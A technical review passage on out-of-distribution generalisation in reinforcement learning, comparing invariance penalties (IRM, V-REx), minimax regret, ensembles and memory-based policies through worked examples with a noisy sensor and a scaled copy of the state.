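Here N_Y and N₂ are independent noise terms, and the correct weight on X₂ is zero. The noise in X₂ differs between environments in the FOU cases, while the noise in Y does so in the FEU cases. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, averaged over seven trials.

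| Case | Weights on | IRM | V-REx | V-REx with noise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOU (noise in the effect varies) | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| FOU | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| FEU (noise in the target varies) | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| FEU | Effects | 0.103 | 19.15 | 1.036 |

V-REx did about as well as IRM when the noise in the effect varied. When the noise in the target varied, its error on the non-causal weights was 19.15, compared with 0.10 for IRM.

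Krueger and colleagues derive the reason from the formula for the loss. Let the prediction be aX₁ + bX₂, and let σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² be the variances of X₁, N_Y and N₂. The mean squared error is

(a + c(bk − 1))² σ₁² + (bk − 1)² σ_Y² + b² σ₂².

If only σ₂² differs between environments, the losses can be equal only if b = 0. The loss is then lowest at a = c, which gives the causal model. If only σ_Y² differs, the losses can be equal only if b = 1/k, and the loss is then lowest at a = 0. In this case the method selects the anti-causal model, which predicts the target from its effect alone.

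As an example of this failure, let c = k = 1 and σ₁² = σ₂² = 1, and let σ_Y² be 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The causal predictor has losses of 1 and 4. The anti-causal predictor, which predicts Y by X₂, has a loss of 1 in both environments, so its loss is lower on average and has no variance across environments. If k later changes from 1 to −1 in an environment where σ_Y² is 1, the anti-causal predictor's loss rises to 9, while the causal predictor's loss stays at 1.

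The derivation accounts for the large non-causal weights in the FEU case, but it predicts a weight of zero on the cause, whereas the table shows that V-REx estimated the causal weights almost correctly. The simulations had several inputs and a penalty of finite strength, which may explain the difference.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of the target in each environment, Var(Y_e), from that environment's loss before comparing losses. This reduced the error on the non-causal weights in the FEU case to about 1, still ten times that of IRM, and made the other three errors much larger (last column of the table).

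One likely problem is that Var(Y_e), which equals c²σ₁² + σ_Y², includes the variation that X₁ causes as well as the noise. After the subtraction, the causal predictor has an adjusted loss of −c²σ₁², which is the same in every environment only if the variance of X₁ is. A predictor that always outputs zero has an adjusted loss of zero in every environment, so it satisfies the adjusted requirement perfectly. A proper baseline would be the loss of the best possible predictor in each environment, which nobody knows in advance.

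*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) works out how the penalty acts during training. With the average loss in the objective instead of the sum, gradient descent multiplies the gradient from environment e by

(1/m)[1 + 2β(R_e − R̄)],

where R̄ is the average of the m losses. The factor is negative when an environment's loss is more than 1/(2β) below the average, and training then deliberately increases that loss. This is useful if the low loss comes from a spurious feature. If it comes from a quiet environment, the noisy environment's loss cannot fall to match it, so the penalty can only make predictions in the quiet environment worse.

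### When some inputs are harder than others

Noise that varies between inputs causes the same problem when the environments also differ in how often those inputs occur. This combination is likely in control tasks, where a policy may reach hard states more often in one environment than in another. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) tested this combination in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, using versions of Colored MNIST in which the chance of a wrong label depended on the digit.

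Wong and colleagues first compared a predictor that used only the digit with one that used only the colour. When both training environments had the same mix of digits, the V-REx penalty correctly favoured the digit (zero, against 0.0054 for the colour). When the mix differed, it favoured the colour, which is the spurious feature (0.0004, against 0.0011 for the digit). On the images themselves, the differing mix reduced test accuracy from 67.4% to 58.2% for V-REx and from 67.2% to 61.3% for IRM. In theory IRM still finds the invariant predictor when the mix differs, but they argue that it needs more data, because its penalty averages gradients over the whole dataset and can hide violations that affect few examples.

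Their alternative reweights the losses before comparing them. For each pair of environments, it multiplies the loss on an example from one by the probability density of that example's invariant features in the other. Suppose that a predictor has a loss of 0.1 on easy inputs and 0.4 on hard ones, and that easy inputs make up 80% of environment A and 20% of environment B. The ordinary losses are 0.16 in A and 0.34 in B. The weighted loss in A is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the weighted loss in B is the same. Reweighting therefore removes the difference caused by input frequencies, but it generally would not remove one caused by a spurious feature.

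The method reached 75.1% with equal mixes and 74.7% with different ones. However, all these scores depend on validation data from the test environment, and the average on five DomainBed datasets was 62.5%, compared with 62.0% for pooled training. Computing the weights also requires the densities of the invariant features, but the learner is still trying to find those features. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the densities and training the predictor, but this process is not guaranteed to converge. In reinforcement learning, the densities would also change with every policy update.

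### Noise in the sensors

IRM tolerates differences between environments in target noise, but not in input noise. In the pole example, the best weight on the noisy angle was about 0.91, with sensor noise of variance 0.1. In an environment with sensor noise of variance 0.5, the best weight would be 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. No single weight is optimal in both, so the estimate that IRM is supposed to find fails IRM's requirement that the same weight be optimal in every environment. Such differences in sensor quality are common in partially observable tasks.

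Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, show how severe this failure can be. In their simplest case, the label is +1 or −1. One input matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, and a spurious input matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The predictor is linear, and its loss is half the squared error. The table gives the loss in a test environment where the spurious input matches the label 10% of the time.

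| Training environments | Pooled training | IRMv1 | V-REx | Best invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor noise | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Different sensor noise | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

IRMv1 and V-REx have infinitely strong penalties here. Without sensor noise, four predictors have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero, and the one with the lowest training loss relies on the spurious input. When sensor noise differs between the two environments, both methods give every input a weight of zero. They therefore always predict zero, which gives a loss of 0.50, worse than that of pooled training.

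Full Colored MNIST gave a similar result. Without added noise, IRMv1 and V-REx averaged 67.5% and 69.0% accuracy over 100 runs. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 in one training environment, they averaged 36.9% and 43.2% on clean test images, compared with 35.4% for pooled training.

Jin and colleagues propose penalising the variance, across environments, of the covariance between prediction and target (which they call a correlation). Independent sensor noise does not change this covariance. Their method averaged 53.7% in the same test, and it would also work in the pole example, where the covariance between the estimate and the true angle is (a + bη) times the variance of the angle. If that variance is the same at η = 1 and η = 2, the covariances are equal only when b = 0. But the penalty is sensitive to covariate shift. If a policy swings the pole more widely in one environment, the variance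 of the angle changes there, so the covariance differs even for the invariant estimate.

### Equal returns are not equal prediction losses

The penalties so far apply to prediction losses. One could instead penalise the variance of the returns, since the agent is supposed to maximise return, but the two variances can behave very differently. If one environment gives a reward of exactly 3 per step and another exactly 2, their returns differ but both are perfectly predictable. Two environments can also have the same average return while the reward is much noisier in one of them.

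A difference in the best achievable return therefore need not affect a penalty on prediction losses, although it can do so indirectly, for example because squared errors grow with the size of the rewards. It directly affects a penalty on returns. In an invented example, the best policy returns 900 in a quiet environment and 600 in a noisy one, where no policy can do better. A worse policy returns 600 in both.

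| Policy | Return, quiet | Return, noisy | Sum | Variance | Regret, quiet | Regret, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 22,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

Suppose training maximises the sum of the returns minus β times their variance. The best policy scores 1,500 − 22,500β and the worse one scores 1,200, so the worse policy scores higher once β exceeds 300/22,500, or about 0.0133. The worse policy earns a third less in the quiet environment and no more in the noisy one. The threshold also depends on the units of reward. If all rewards were a thousand times smaller, it would be 13.3, so a value of β that is harmless in one task could make training favour the worse policy in another.

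Maximising the worst-case return does not solve the problem either. Both policies have a worst case of 600, so this objective does not favour the better one.

### Comparing each environment with its own best

The last two columns of the table use regret, which is the best achievable return in an environment minus the policy's return there. The best policy has no regret in either environment, although its returns differ by 300. The worse policy has a regret of 300 in the quiet environment, so minimising the largest regret (minimax regret) selects the best policy. The unavoidable effects of noise and a weak motor cancel in the subtraction because they lower both the policy's return and the best achievable return.

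Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make the same argument for supervised learning, where regret is a predictor's loss minus the lowest loss available in that environment. In one of their examples, the target is always 0.1 in one environment, and 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 in both environments. Predicting 0.3 gives expected squared errors of 0.04 and 0.29, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, even though 0.3 is midway between the true means of 0.1 and 0.5, because noise adds 0.25 to both predictions' errors in the second environment. V-REx would also select 0.6 for any β above about 11.5. Minimax regret selects 0.3, because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

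Regret can also mislead, because its benchmark can come from a predictor nobody would use. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, one predictor has losses of 0 and 1 in two environments, a second has 0.5 and 0.9, and a third has slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. Minimax regret selects the second, although the third seems more sensible. The first predictor sets the benchmark at 0 in the first environment, so the third has a maximum regret slightly above 0.5, while the second has a maximum regret of exactly 0.5.

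IRM's requirement already contains a form of regret because it compares the final predictor with the best one for each environment, so it tolerates noise in the target. *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) turns this requirement into a penalty with a different benchmark. For each environment, it trains one predictor with that environment's data and one without, then penalises the difference between their losses there. When the penalty is small, a predictor that uses the representation can transfer to an environment it has not seen. The method is supervised, but Agarwal and Zhang point out that researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data, had earlier subtracted residual noise from their objectives for a similar reason.

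### Minimax regret and goal misgeneralisation

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test in reinforcement learning of using regret to counter a spurious feature. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In one of the paper's tasks, a mouse in a maze earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which lies on a dish in most training mazes. A policy that heads for the dish does well until the cheese and the dish are in different places, so the position of the dish is a spurious feature.

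Two theorems, one about average return and one about regret, apply when returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the first, if at most a fraction ε of training mazes separate the two goals, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal in every maze that separates them. This proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Minimax regret excludes such a policy, because any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return under every mix of mazes. This second result holds because the policy observes the whole maze, so some policy has no regret in any maze, and a policy within ε of the minimum can have a regret of at most ε in each maze.

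That argument weakens under partial observability. If two environments look the same but require different actions, no single policy is best in both, so the minimum worst-case regret is above zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound grows to account for this minimum.

Their experiments used three maze tasks. The share of training mazes that separated the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. Policies trained on a fixed random mix of mazes pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two tasks and 1% in the dish task. The regret-based methods kept a collection of mazes in which the current policy had high estimated regret and trained on those. In the task where the cheese was usually in a corner, all of these methods learned the right goal with a share of 1%. The strongest method also edited the mazes in its collection, and when it was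 given the exact best return for each maze, it learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero.

With a realistic estimate of the best return, the same method sometimes did worse than the fixed random mix in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The estimate was the highest return observed in a maze. A policy that collected too many keys rarely earned a high return, even by chance, so the mazes where it was failing did not appear to have high regret.

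Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that maximising the worst-case return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when the best possible return in some mazes is low. Those mazes determine the worst case whatever the policy does, so failures in other mazes do not affect it. They did not compare regret with IRM or V-REx. Unlike invariant prediction, their methods assume that the trainer can generate or find mazes where the spurious feature fails and can give correct rewards there.

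### What regret costs to estimate

The best return is unknown in most tasks, and each way of estimating it has a drawback. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several methods. PAIRED trains a second agent as the benchmark, which can approximate the regret badly when that agent gets no useful learning signal. FARR trains a near-optimal policy for every environment it evaluates, which takes a lot of training when each one needs many attempts to learn. ACCEL, the editing method in the maze experiments, originally used an easily computed substitute for regret called positive value loss. *TRACED* (2025) defines this as the average positive part of the errors in the agent's predictions of return.

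Easily computed estimates of regret can bring back the noise that regret was supposed to remove. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that these estimates may direct training towards tasks where the agent does poorly because of randomness. One such estimate subtracts the policy's average return from its highest observed return. Suppose that an optimal policy averages 600 in a noisy environment, with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of 100. The best of 100 attempts will be about 850 on average, giving an estimated regret of 250 when the true regret is zero. With a standard deviation of 10, the estimate would be only 25. Positive value loss has a similar bias because it counts only positive errors, which randomness produces even when the value predictions are right on average.

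Researchers are still working on better regret estimates, partly because the theoretical guarantee is strong. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that if the agent and the process that chooses its environments reach an equilibrium, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable environment. Estimation is much simpler in an experiment with two fixed training environments, because training one specialist policy in each would provide the benchmarks and require only two additional training runs.

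Even exact regret would not have helped in the pole example. A specialist at η = 1 or η = 2 reads the noise-free copy and has no error, so every estimate's regret equals its error. Minimax regret over those two scales therefore selects the estimate with equal training errors, which did worst at η = 3. If training also included η = 3, minimax regret would select an estimate with weights of about 0.71 on the noisy angle and 0.14 on the copy. Its largest error at the three scales would be 0.071, compared with 0.091 for the estimate that ignores the copy, but its error at η = 10 would be about 1.4. Minimax regret makes the agent robust over the training environments, but does not require it to stop using a feature whose meaning changes.

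## Inferring the environment instead of ignoring the feature

An invariant policy discards the scaled copy and so loses the most accurate measurement available. A policy with memory can instead work out the scale factor during an attempt and then use the copy. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019) argue more generally, in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, that a policy should identify and exploit the particular properties of its environment instead of being invariant to them.

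### Estimating the scale factor

The noisy sensor is enough to calibrate the copy. The following calculation extends the pole example and, like it, does not come from any of the papers. At step t the agent observes the noisy angle z_t = θ_t + ε_t and the copy c_t = ηθ_t. After T steps, it can regress the noisy angle on the copy, which gives the slope

k = Σ z_t c_t / Σ c_t².

The slope estimates 1/η, so the agent can estimate the current angle as k c_T. The error of this estimate is

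θ_T · Σ ε_t θ_t / Σ θ_t².

The scale factor cancels, so the method is equally accurate at every η, including values that never occurred in training. For given angles, the variance of the error is 0.1 θ_T² / Σ θ_t², where 0.1 is the variance of the sensor noise. If the angles are independent draws from one distribution, θ_T² makes up 1/T of the sum on average, so the expected squared error is 0.1/T. After ten steps this is 0.01, compared with 0.091 for the memoryless estimate that ignores the copy. If the agent stops calibrating after ten steps and applies the slope to new, normally distributed angles, the expected squared error is 0.1/(T − 2), or 0.0125.

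In a real task the angles are not independent, because a pole moves only slightly from one step to the next. While a policy holds the pole almost upright, the angle and its copy are both close to zero whatever the scale factor is, so even a long run of readings gives little information about η. Ten readings at a tenth of the usual angle add a tenth as much to Σ θ_t² as one ordinary reading, so it would take about 1,000 of these small readings to match ten ordinary ones.

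An agent could speed this up by swinging the pole deliberately at the start. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta trained a separate policy for this kind of probing, and rewarded it when its trajectory made the environment's later behaviour easier to predict. A second policy performed the task, with the resulting information as an extra input. In new environments, this combination did significantly better than commonly used generalisation methods.

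Slow movement also makes the copy less useful. If the angle hardly changes, an agent can average its recent noisy readings, which for a constant angle gives an error of 0.1/T without using the copy. Part of the advantage over the invariant estimate therefore comes from memory itself, and a fair comparison would give both policies memory.

### Telling two scales apart

An agent trained at η = 1 and η = 2 only has to decide which of the two scales it faces, so it may not learn to estimate η in general. A simple rule is to divide the copy by 1 or by 2, whichever brings it closer to the noisy readings. The table compares this rule's mean squared errors with those of the other estimates, for normally distributed angles and noise.

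| Estimate of the angle | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy angle only, one observation | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Copy divided by 1 or 2, one observation | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.262 |
| Copy divided by 1 or 2, ten steps | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.250 |
| Copy times estimated slope, ten steps | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

After ten steps, the two-way rule has a much lower training error than the general estimate because it relies on only two scales occurring in training. Training therefore favours the narrower skill. At η = 3, the rule settles on a scale of 2 and overestimates every angle by half, which is worse than the 0.185 from pooled training.

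The rule in the second row of the table needs no memory. The ratio of the copy to the noisy angle in a single observation gives some information about the scale, and a nonlinear network can learn to use it. The invariance penalties may not prevent this. The rule's two training errors are low and almost equal, so V-REx selects the invariant estimate only if β is in the tens of thousands. IRMv1 excludes this rule once λ exceeds about 5, but excludes the ten-step version only if λ is in the thousands. If the observations reveal the environment completely, a network can decode the copy separately in each training environment and make no error in any of them. Both penalties are then zero, although the network relies entirely on the copy.

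Zhang and colleagues note a related difficulty in block MDPs, where generalisation can become arbitrarily hard if the environments never produce the same observations. They concentrate on cases where the observations overlap in structured ways. The environment label in their cart and pole test also makes it possible to decode each environment's observations separately.

The nearest experimental evidence for the loophole comes from Colored MNIST. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues trained a deep network on pooled data until it fitted its training images almost perfectly. Both the IRM and V-REx penalties fell close to zero, although neither was part of the objective. The network had memorised images rather than decoded a feature by environment, but the effect on the penalties is the same, because tiny losses in every environment leave almost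 nothing to penalise. Krueger and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty after a network has learned predictive features but before it starts to memorise. They based this advice on the same Colored MNIST runs and say it needs testing on another task.

Invariance and memory are compatible in principle. The general estimate in the last row has the same error and the same best multiplier at every scale, so an invariance penalty would not force a policy with memory to stop using the copy. However, the penalty would do little to favour that estimate over the two-way rule. More training scales would help, because a rule that handles each scale separately becomes harder to learn as the number of scales grows.

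*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) shows such a transition in supervised experiments. The researchers generated many tasks by applying random linear maps to the inputs and shuffling the output labels. With enough tasks, transformers (networks that process a whole sequence of past examples) switched from memorising tasks to a method that worked on unseen ones. The paper suggests that this kind of learning may need about as many distinct tasks as ordinary supervised learning needs examples. Inferring a single scale factor should take fewer tasks, because it is far simpler than a random map of a whole image, but two is very few.

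Even 128 environments can be too few for a recurrent policy, which carries a memory from step to step. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) trained such a policy on 128 mazes, hiding the walls and the goal so that it saw only its own position. The policy memorised routes through the training mazes and never did better in new mazes than the random policy it started from. It overfitted even though its observations contained almost nothing specific to each maze, so the experiment is also evidence against relying on invariant observations alone.

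### Uncertainty about the task

The argument for memory also applies when the current observation fully determines the state. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, consider a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot learns to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. Maps of new zoos are also accurate, but the robot may misread them, and if it misreads more than 5%, looking through the windows works better. The map resembles the scaled copy, which is perfect in training and unreliable elsewhere, and the windows resemble the noisy sensor.

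Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. The construction starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the tasks that the agent might face. Training data rule out some tasks and make others more likely, which gives a posterior distribution. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then works as follows:

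1. Chance selects one task from the posterior.
2. The agent acts in that task until the episode ends, and observes its state at every step.
3. The agent never observes which task chance selected.

If the true task comes from the prior, a policy's return in this process equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new conditions is therefore the best policy for a partially observable problem, even if every task is fully observable. In the scaled-copy experiment, the hidden part would include the scale η. An agent trained at scales 1 and 2 does not know the next scale, but its early observations are evidence about it.

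The best policy in such a problem generally uses memory. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. An agent must name the item in an image, and it loses one point for each wrong guess until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained it on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. On a new image, the policy either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. An agent that guessed at random after a first mistake did better on test images, as did one that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, so comparing their training returns would not have shown which strategies were better.

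For example, suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36. An agent that eliminates wrong answers makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the likelier label makes 7.2, because when that label is wrong, it repeats it 20 times. The best policy without memory chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, and makes about 0.96 wrong guesses.

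Uncertainty about the task can be ignored if one policy is best in every task in the posterior. This case favours an invariant policy. The pole example is different because no single memoryless rule is best at every scale. Being best in nearly all tasks is not enough. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of tasks and −200 per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in 99% of tasks but loses 1.01 per step on average, about twice as much as choosing at random between that action and doing nothing.

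For an agent without memory, the safest action may not be the best one in any single task. In another construction by Ghosh and colleagues, two tasks are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first task and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third gives 0 in both. A memoryless agent should take the third. Adding randomness everywhere, as the entropy bonus in Soft Actor-Critic does, can also fail badly, because the agent should act randomly only where it is unsure.

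These results suggest that better features are not enough. Ghosh and colleagues say that the choice of representation alone can't fully solve the problem, because the objective treats the training tasks as the only tasks. Their alternative is limited by its prior. If the agent's prior gives no probability to η = 3, the best policy under its posterior may still do badly there.

### An ensemble that accounts for the uncertainty

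The exact posterior is intractable for tasks with image observations, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP draws several random samples of the training levels, with replacement, and trains one policy on each. The final policy combines these by giving each action the highest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. An action therefore stays available if even one policy favours it. During training, each policy maximises its own return minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy.

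The penalty follows from a lower bound on the combined policy's return, which is at least the members' average return minus a term that grows with their disagreement. That term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor γ of 0.99, so the bound shows why agreement matters but guarantees little in practice.

The main test used four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. LEEP trained four policies, while the baseline trained a single policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and an entropy bonus. Both used the same total number of training steps. Over five random seeds, LEEP achieved clearly higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched the baseline in BigFish with less variation between seeds. LEEP also had a smaller gap between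 training and test returns in all four games. Poorer training does not explain the smaller gap, because LEEP's training returns were equal to or higher than the baseline's.

With only 50 training levels in Maze, the baseline's test return fell as training continued and ended below that of its random starting policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Two variants, one with four policies but no disagreement penalty and one that averaged the members' probabilities, did better than the baseline in Maze but worse than LEEP, so both the penalty and the way of combining policies contributed. Ghosh and colleagues chose the penalty weight by a search on Maze, which makes the Heist and Dodgeball results somewhat stronger evidence than the Maze results.

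LEEP's policies are memoryless, so the test supports taking uncertainty into account but does not show that agents can identify an environment as they act. The test did not include scaled copies or an invariance penalty. With training scales of 1 and 2, each random sample would contain one or both. Policies trained at different scales would respond to the copy differently, and the disagreement penalty might push them towards the noisy sensor. They could also all learn the two-way rule, which would fail at the unseen scale η = 3.

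### Policies with memory under changed observations

Memory helps little if the relationship between state and observation never varied in training. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a recurrent agent learned to adapt in cart-pole and two other classic control tasks, with its observations and actions always in the same order. It failed when the researchers shuffled that order at test time. An architecture designed to treat all orders alike quickly learned which input was which, and its performance did not drop. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), early work on policies that adapt through their history also demonstrated good performance only on tasks similar to the training tasks.

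Researchers can instead vary the observations during training. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this by multiplying observations and actions by random matrices, which greatly increases the number of different tasks. In *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025) built each random observation matrix as a product of a few shared matrices, so that some of the resulting tasks have part of their structure in common. They trained recurrent policies on several types of task and tested them on a type they had never seen. The network's weights were fixed during testing, so the policy could adapt only through its memory over the 16 trials in each episode.

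On a cart-and-pole task with some state variables hidden, one recurrent network reached a peak test return of 4.08 with the new matrices and 2.90 with ordinary random ones, averaged over ten seeds. At the end of training, the returns were 3.63 and 2.10. In a memory task called Repeat First, the final returns were almost identical (−8.21 and −8.24). Hayase and colleagues selected the number of matrices in each product by test return, which favours their method. Both versions also had memory and random observation maps, and the test changed the task as well as the map. The results therefore show that the distribution of training maps matters, but they don't measure how well a policy can infer an unfamiliar map.

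Two other 2025 papers are less relevant to scaled copies than their subjects suggest, because neither changed the mapping from state to observation in the way that a new scale factor does. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* added recurrent memory to agents and tested them with noisy observations, missing observations and altered dynamics. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* inferred a hidden property of the environment from a short history, much as an agent could infer η, but that property affected how the state changed.

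*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) looks more directly at altered sensors. The physical system stayed the same, but the matrix that turns its state into measurements drifted after step 300. A controller that updated its model when its errors rose corrected the resulting bias. A robust controller, designed to tolerate a range of disturbances without identifying them, stayed within its constraints but could not remove the bias. This resembles the contrast between inferring a scale and being insensitive to it, although robust control is not an invariance penalty.

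Other systems had help that memory alone does not provide. A policy trained on many sensor layouts in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) coped well when the sensors moved, while a standard network did poorly. The policy received the sensor positions as input, which is like telling the agent η. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), recurrent policies for a simulated running robot recovered from a shifted sensor, and partly from a failed one, by continuing to update their weights during operation. Reward fell significantly when the researchers switched those updates off after a sensor failure, so recurrent memory was not enough by itself.

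With real sensors, the measured benefit of context has been small. *Using context to adapt to sensor drift* (2020) studied a classifier whose sensors changed over time. Giving the classifier information from earlier batches of data raised its average accuracy from 86.9% to 88.2%. The improvement was larger in the last four batches, between 2.5 and 4.3 percentage points. The task was supervised learning, so the classifier could not take actions to probe the sensors.

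A limited search found no study that compares a policy with memory against IRM or V-REx under changed observation maps. The closest comparison of methods, *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (2018), predates both penalties. It tested data augmentation, meta-learning and adversarial training on one simple reinforcement learning problem, and found augmentation effective. For scaled copies, augmentation would multiply the copy by many random factors during training. This would encourage a memoryless policy to ignore the copy and a policy with memory to estimate the scale, so it would also be a suitable setting for comparing memory with IRM and V-REx.

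## Experiments that add scaled copies of the state

The two 2020 experiments with scaled copies tested only whether an agent without memory, which sees one observation at a time, can learn to ignore the copy and so keep working at a new scale factor. The experiments are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Amy Zhang, the first author of the block MDP paper, is also an author of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the other paper. Both teams also used identical settings for Soft Actor-Critic, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 1,024 steps.

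### The modified cart and pole

Zhang and colleagues used cartpole_swingup, the cart and pole task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics tasks. The agent normally observes five numbers: the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the velocities of the cart and pole. Zhang and colleagues added two more: a number identifying the environment, and a copy of the last state variable multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 at test. In the suite's usual order, that variable is the pole's angular velocity. They added Gaussian noise N(0, 0.01) to the original variable but not to the other four.

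The task is therefore only slightly partially observable. If 0.01 is the variance, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second, while a swinging pole moves at several radians per second. In the earlier linear calculation, the agent gains little from the copy if the noise variance is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Pooled training puts a weight of 0.91 on the noisy variable and 0.055 on the copy. Using the copy lowers the average training error by only 8%, compared with 45% before. At η = 3, the pooled estimate has an error of 0.0136, compared with 0.0099 for an estimate that ignores the copy. Without noise, the best weight on the copy is zero.

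In an additional experiment in the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues removed the noise and found, surprisingly, that pooled Soft Actor-Critic still failed to generalise from two environments. The usual explanation, that an agent prefers the copy because it is cleaner, cannot account for this. Perhaps a network keeps some weight on a redundant input because training does little to remove it, and then responds badly when that input leaves its training range.

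Another possible cause of the failure is the environment label, which lets a network decode the copy separately in each training environment. The test environment also needs a label, but the paper does not give its value. If that label was a new number, the agent received two unfamiliar inputs at once. Changing the label while keeping η at 1 would show how much of the failure the label causes.

### How MISA works

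The method of Zhang and colleagues is called MISA, after the model-irrelevance state abstraction that it tries to learn. The version for neural networks divides the information in an observation x between two encoders. A shared encoder φ should keep what matters for the task in every environment, and a separate encoder ψ_e for each environment e takes the rest. Each encoder feeds a model that predicts its own output one step later, given the action a. A decoder D combines the two predictions into a prediction of the next observation x′, with the loss

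J_D = Σ_e E[(D(f_s(a, φ(x)), f_e(a, ψ_e(x))) − x′)²].

Here f_s is the shared model and f_e is the one for environment e. A reward model uses only the shared part:

J_R = Σ_e E[(R(φ(x), a, φ(x′)) − r)²].

These losses do not stop the shared encoder from keeping everything, including the copy. MISA therefore adds a classifier C, which tries to identify the environment from φ(x). The encoder learns to keep the classifier uncertain, and the full objective is

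J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ(x))),

where H is the entropy of the classifier's output, and α_R and α_C are weights. The entropy is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts in each training environment and stores what happens in a separate buffer for that environment.
2. Each environment's own encoder and model learn from its buffer by reducing J_D.
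3. The shared encoder, shared model and reward model learn from all the buffers by reducing J.
4. The classifier learns to identify the environments from the new representation.

For the cart and pole, φ was a single linear layer with 50 outputs, which the actor and critic shared. A linear layer of that size can preserve all seven inputs, so φ excludes the copy only if its weights on the copy are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also added an L1 penalty, which favours representations with many values near zero.

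The classifier pushes the encoder to remove the copy. If φ(x) contains both the copy and the noisy angular velocity, their ratio reveals η almost every time. The copy alone is also informative, because its values are twice as spread out at η = 2. If the angular velocities are normally distributed with the same variance in both environments, the best classifier identifies the environment from one copied value about 66% of the time. Its accuracy is 50% with the noisy variable alone, so the encoder maximises entropy by dropping the copy and the label.

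This reasoning holds only if the agent visits the same states equally often in both environments. If the pole swings faster at η = 2, the true angular velocity also helps the classifier identify the environment, so training pushes the encoder to discard information that the policy needs. Krueger and colleagues make a similar criticism of this family of methods, arguing that it is a mistake to force features to have the same distribution everywhere when the distribution of the target changes. MISA is therefore vulnerable to covariate shift in a way that IRM and V-REx are not, because they constrain predictions or losses instead of the distribution of the features.

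### What the MISA experiment found

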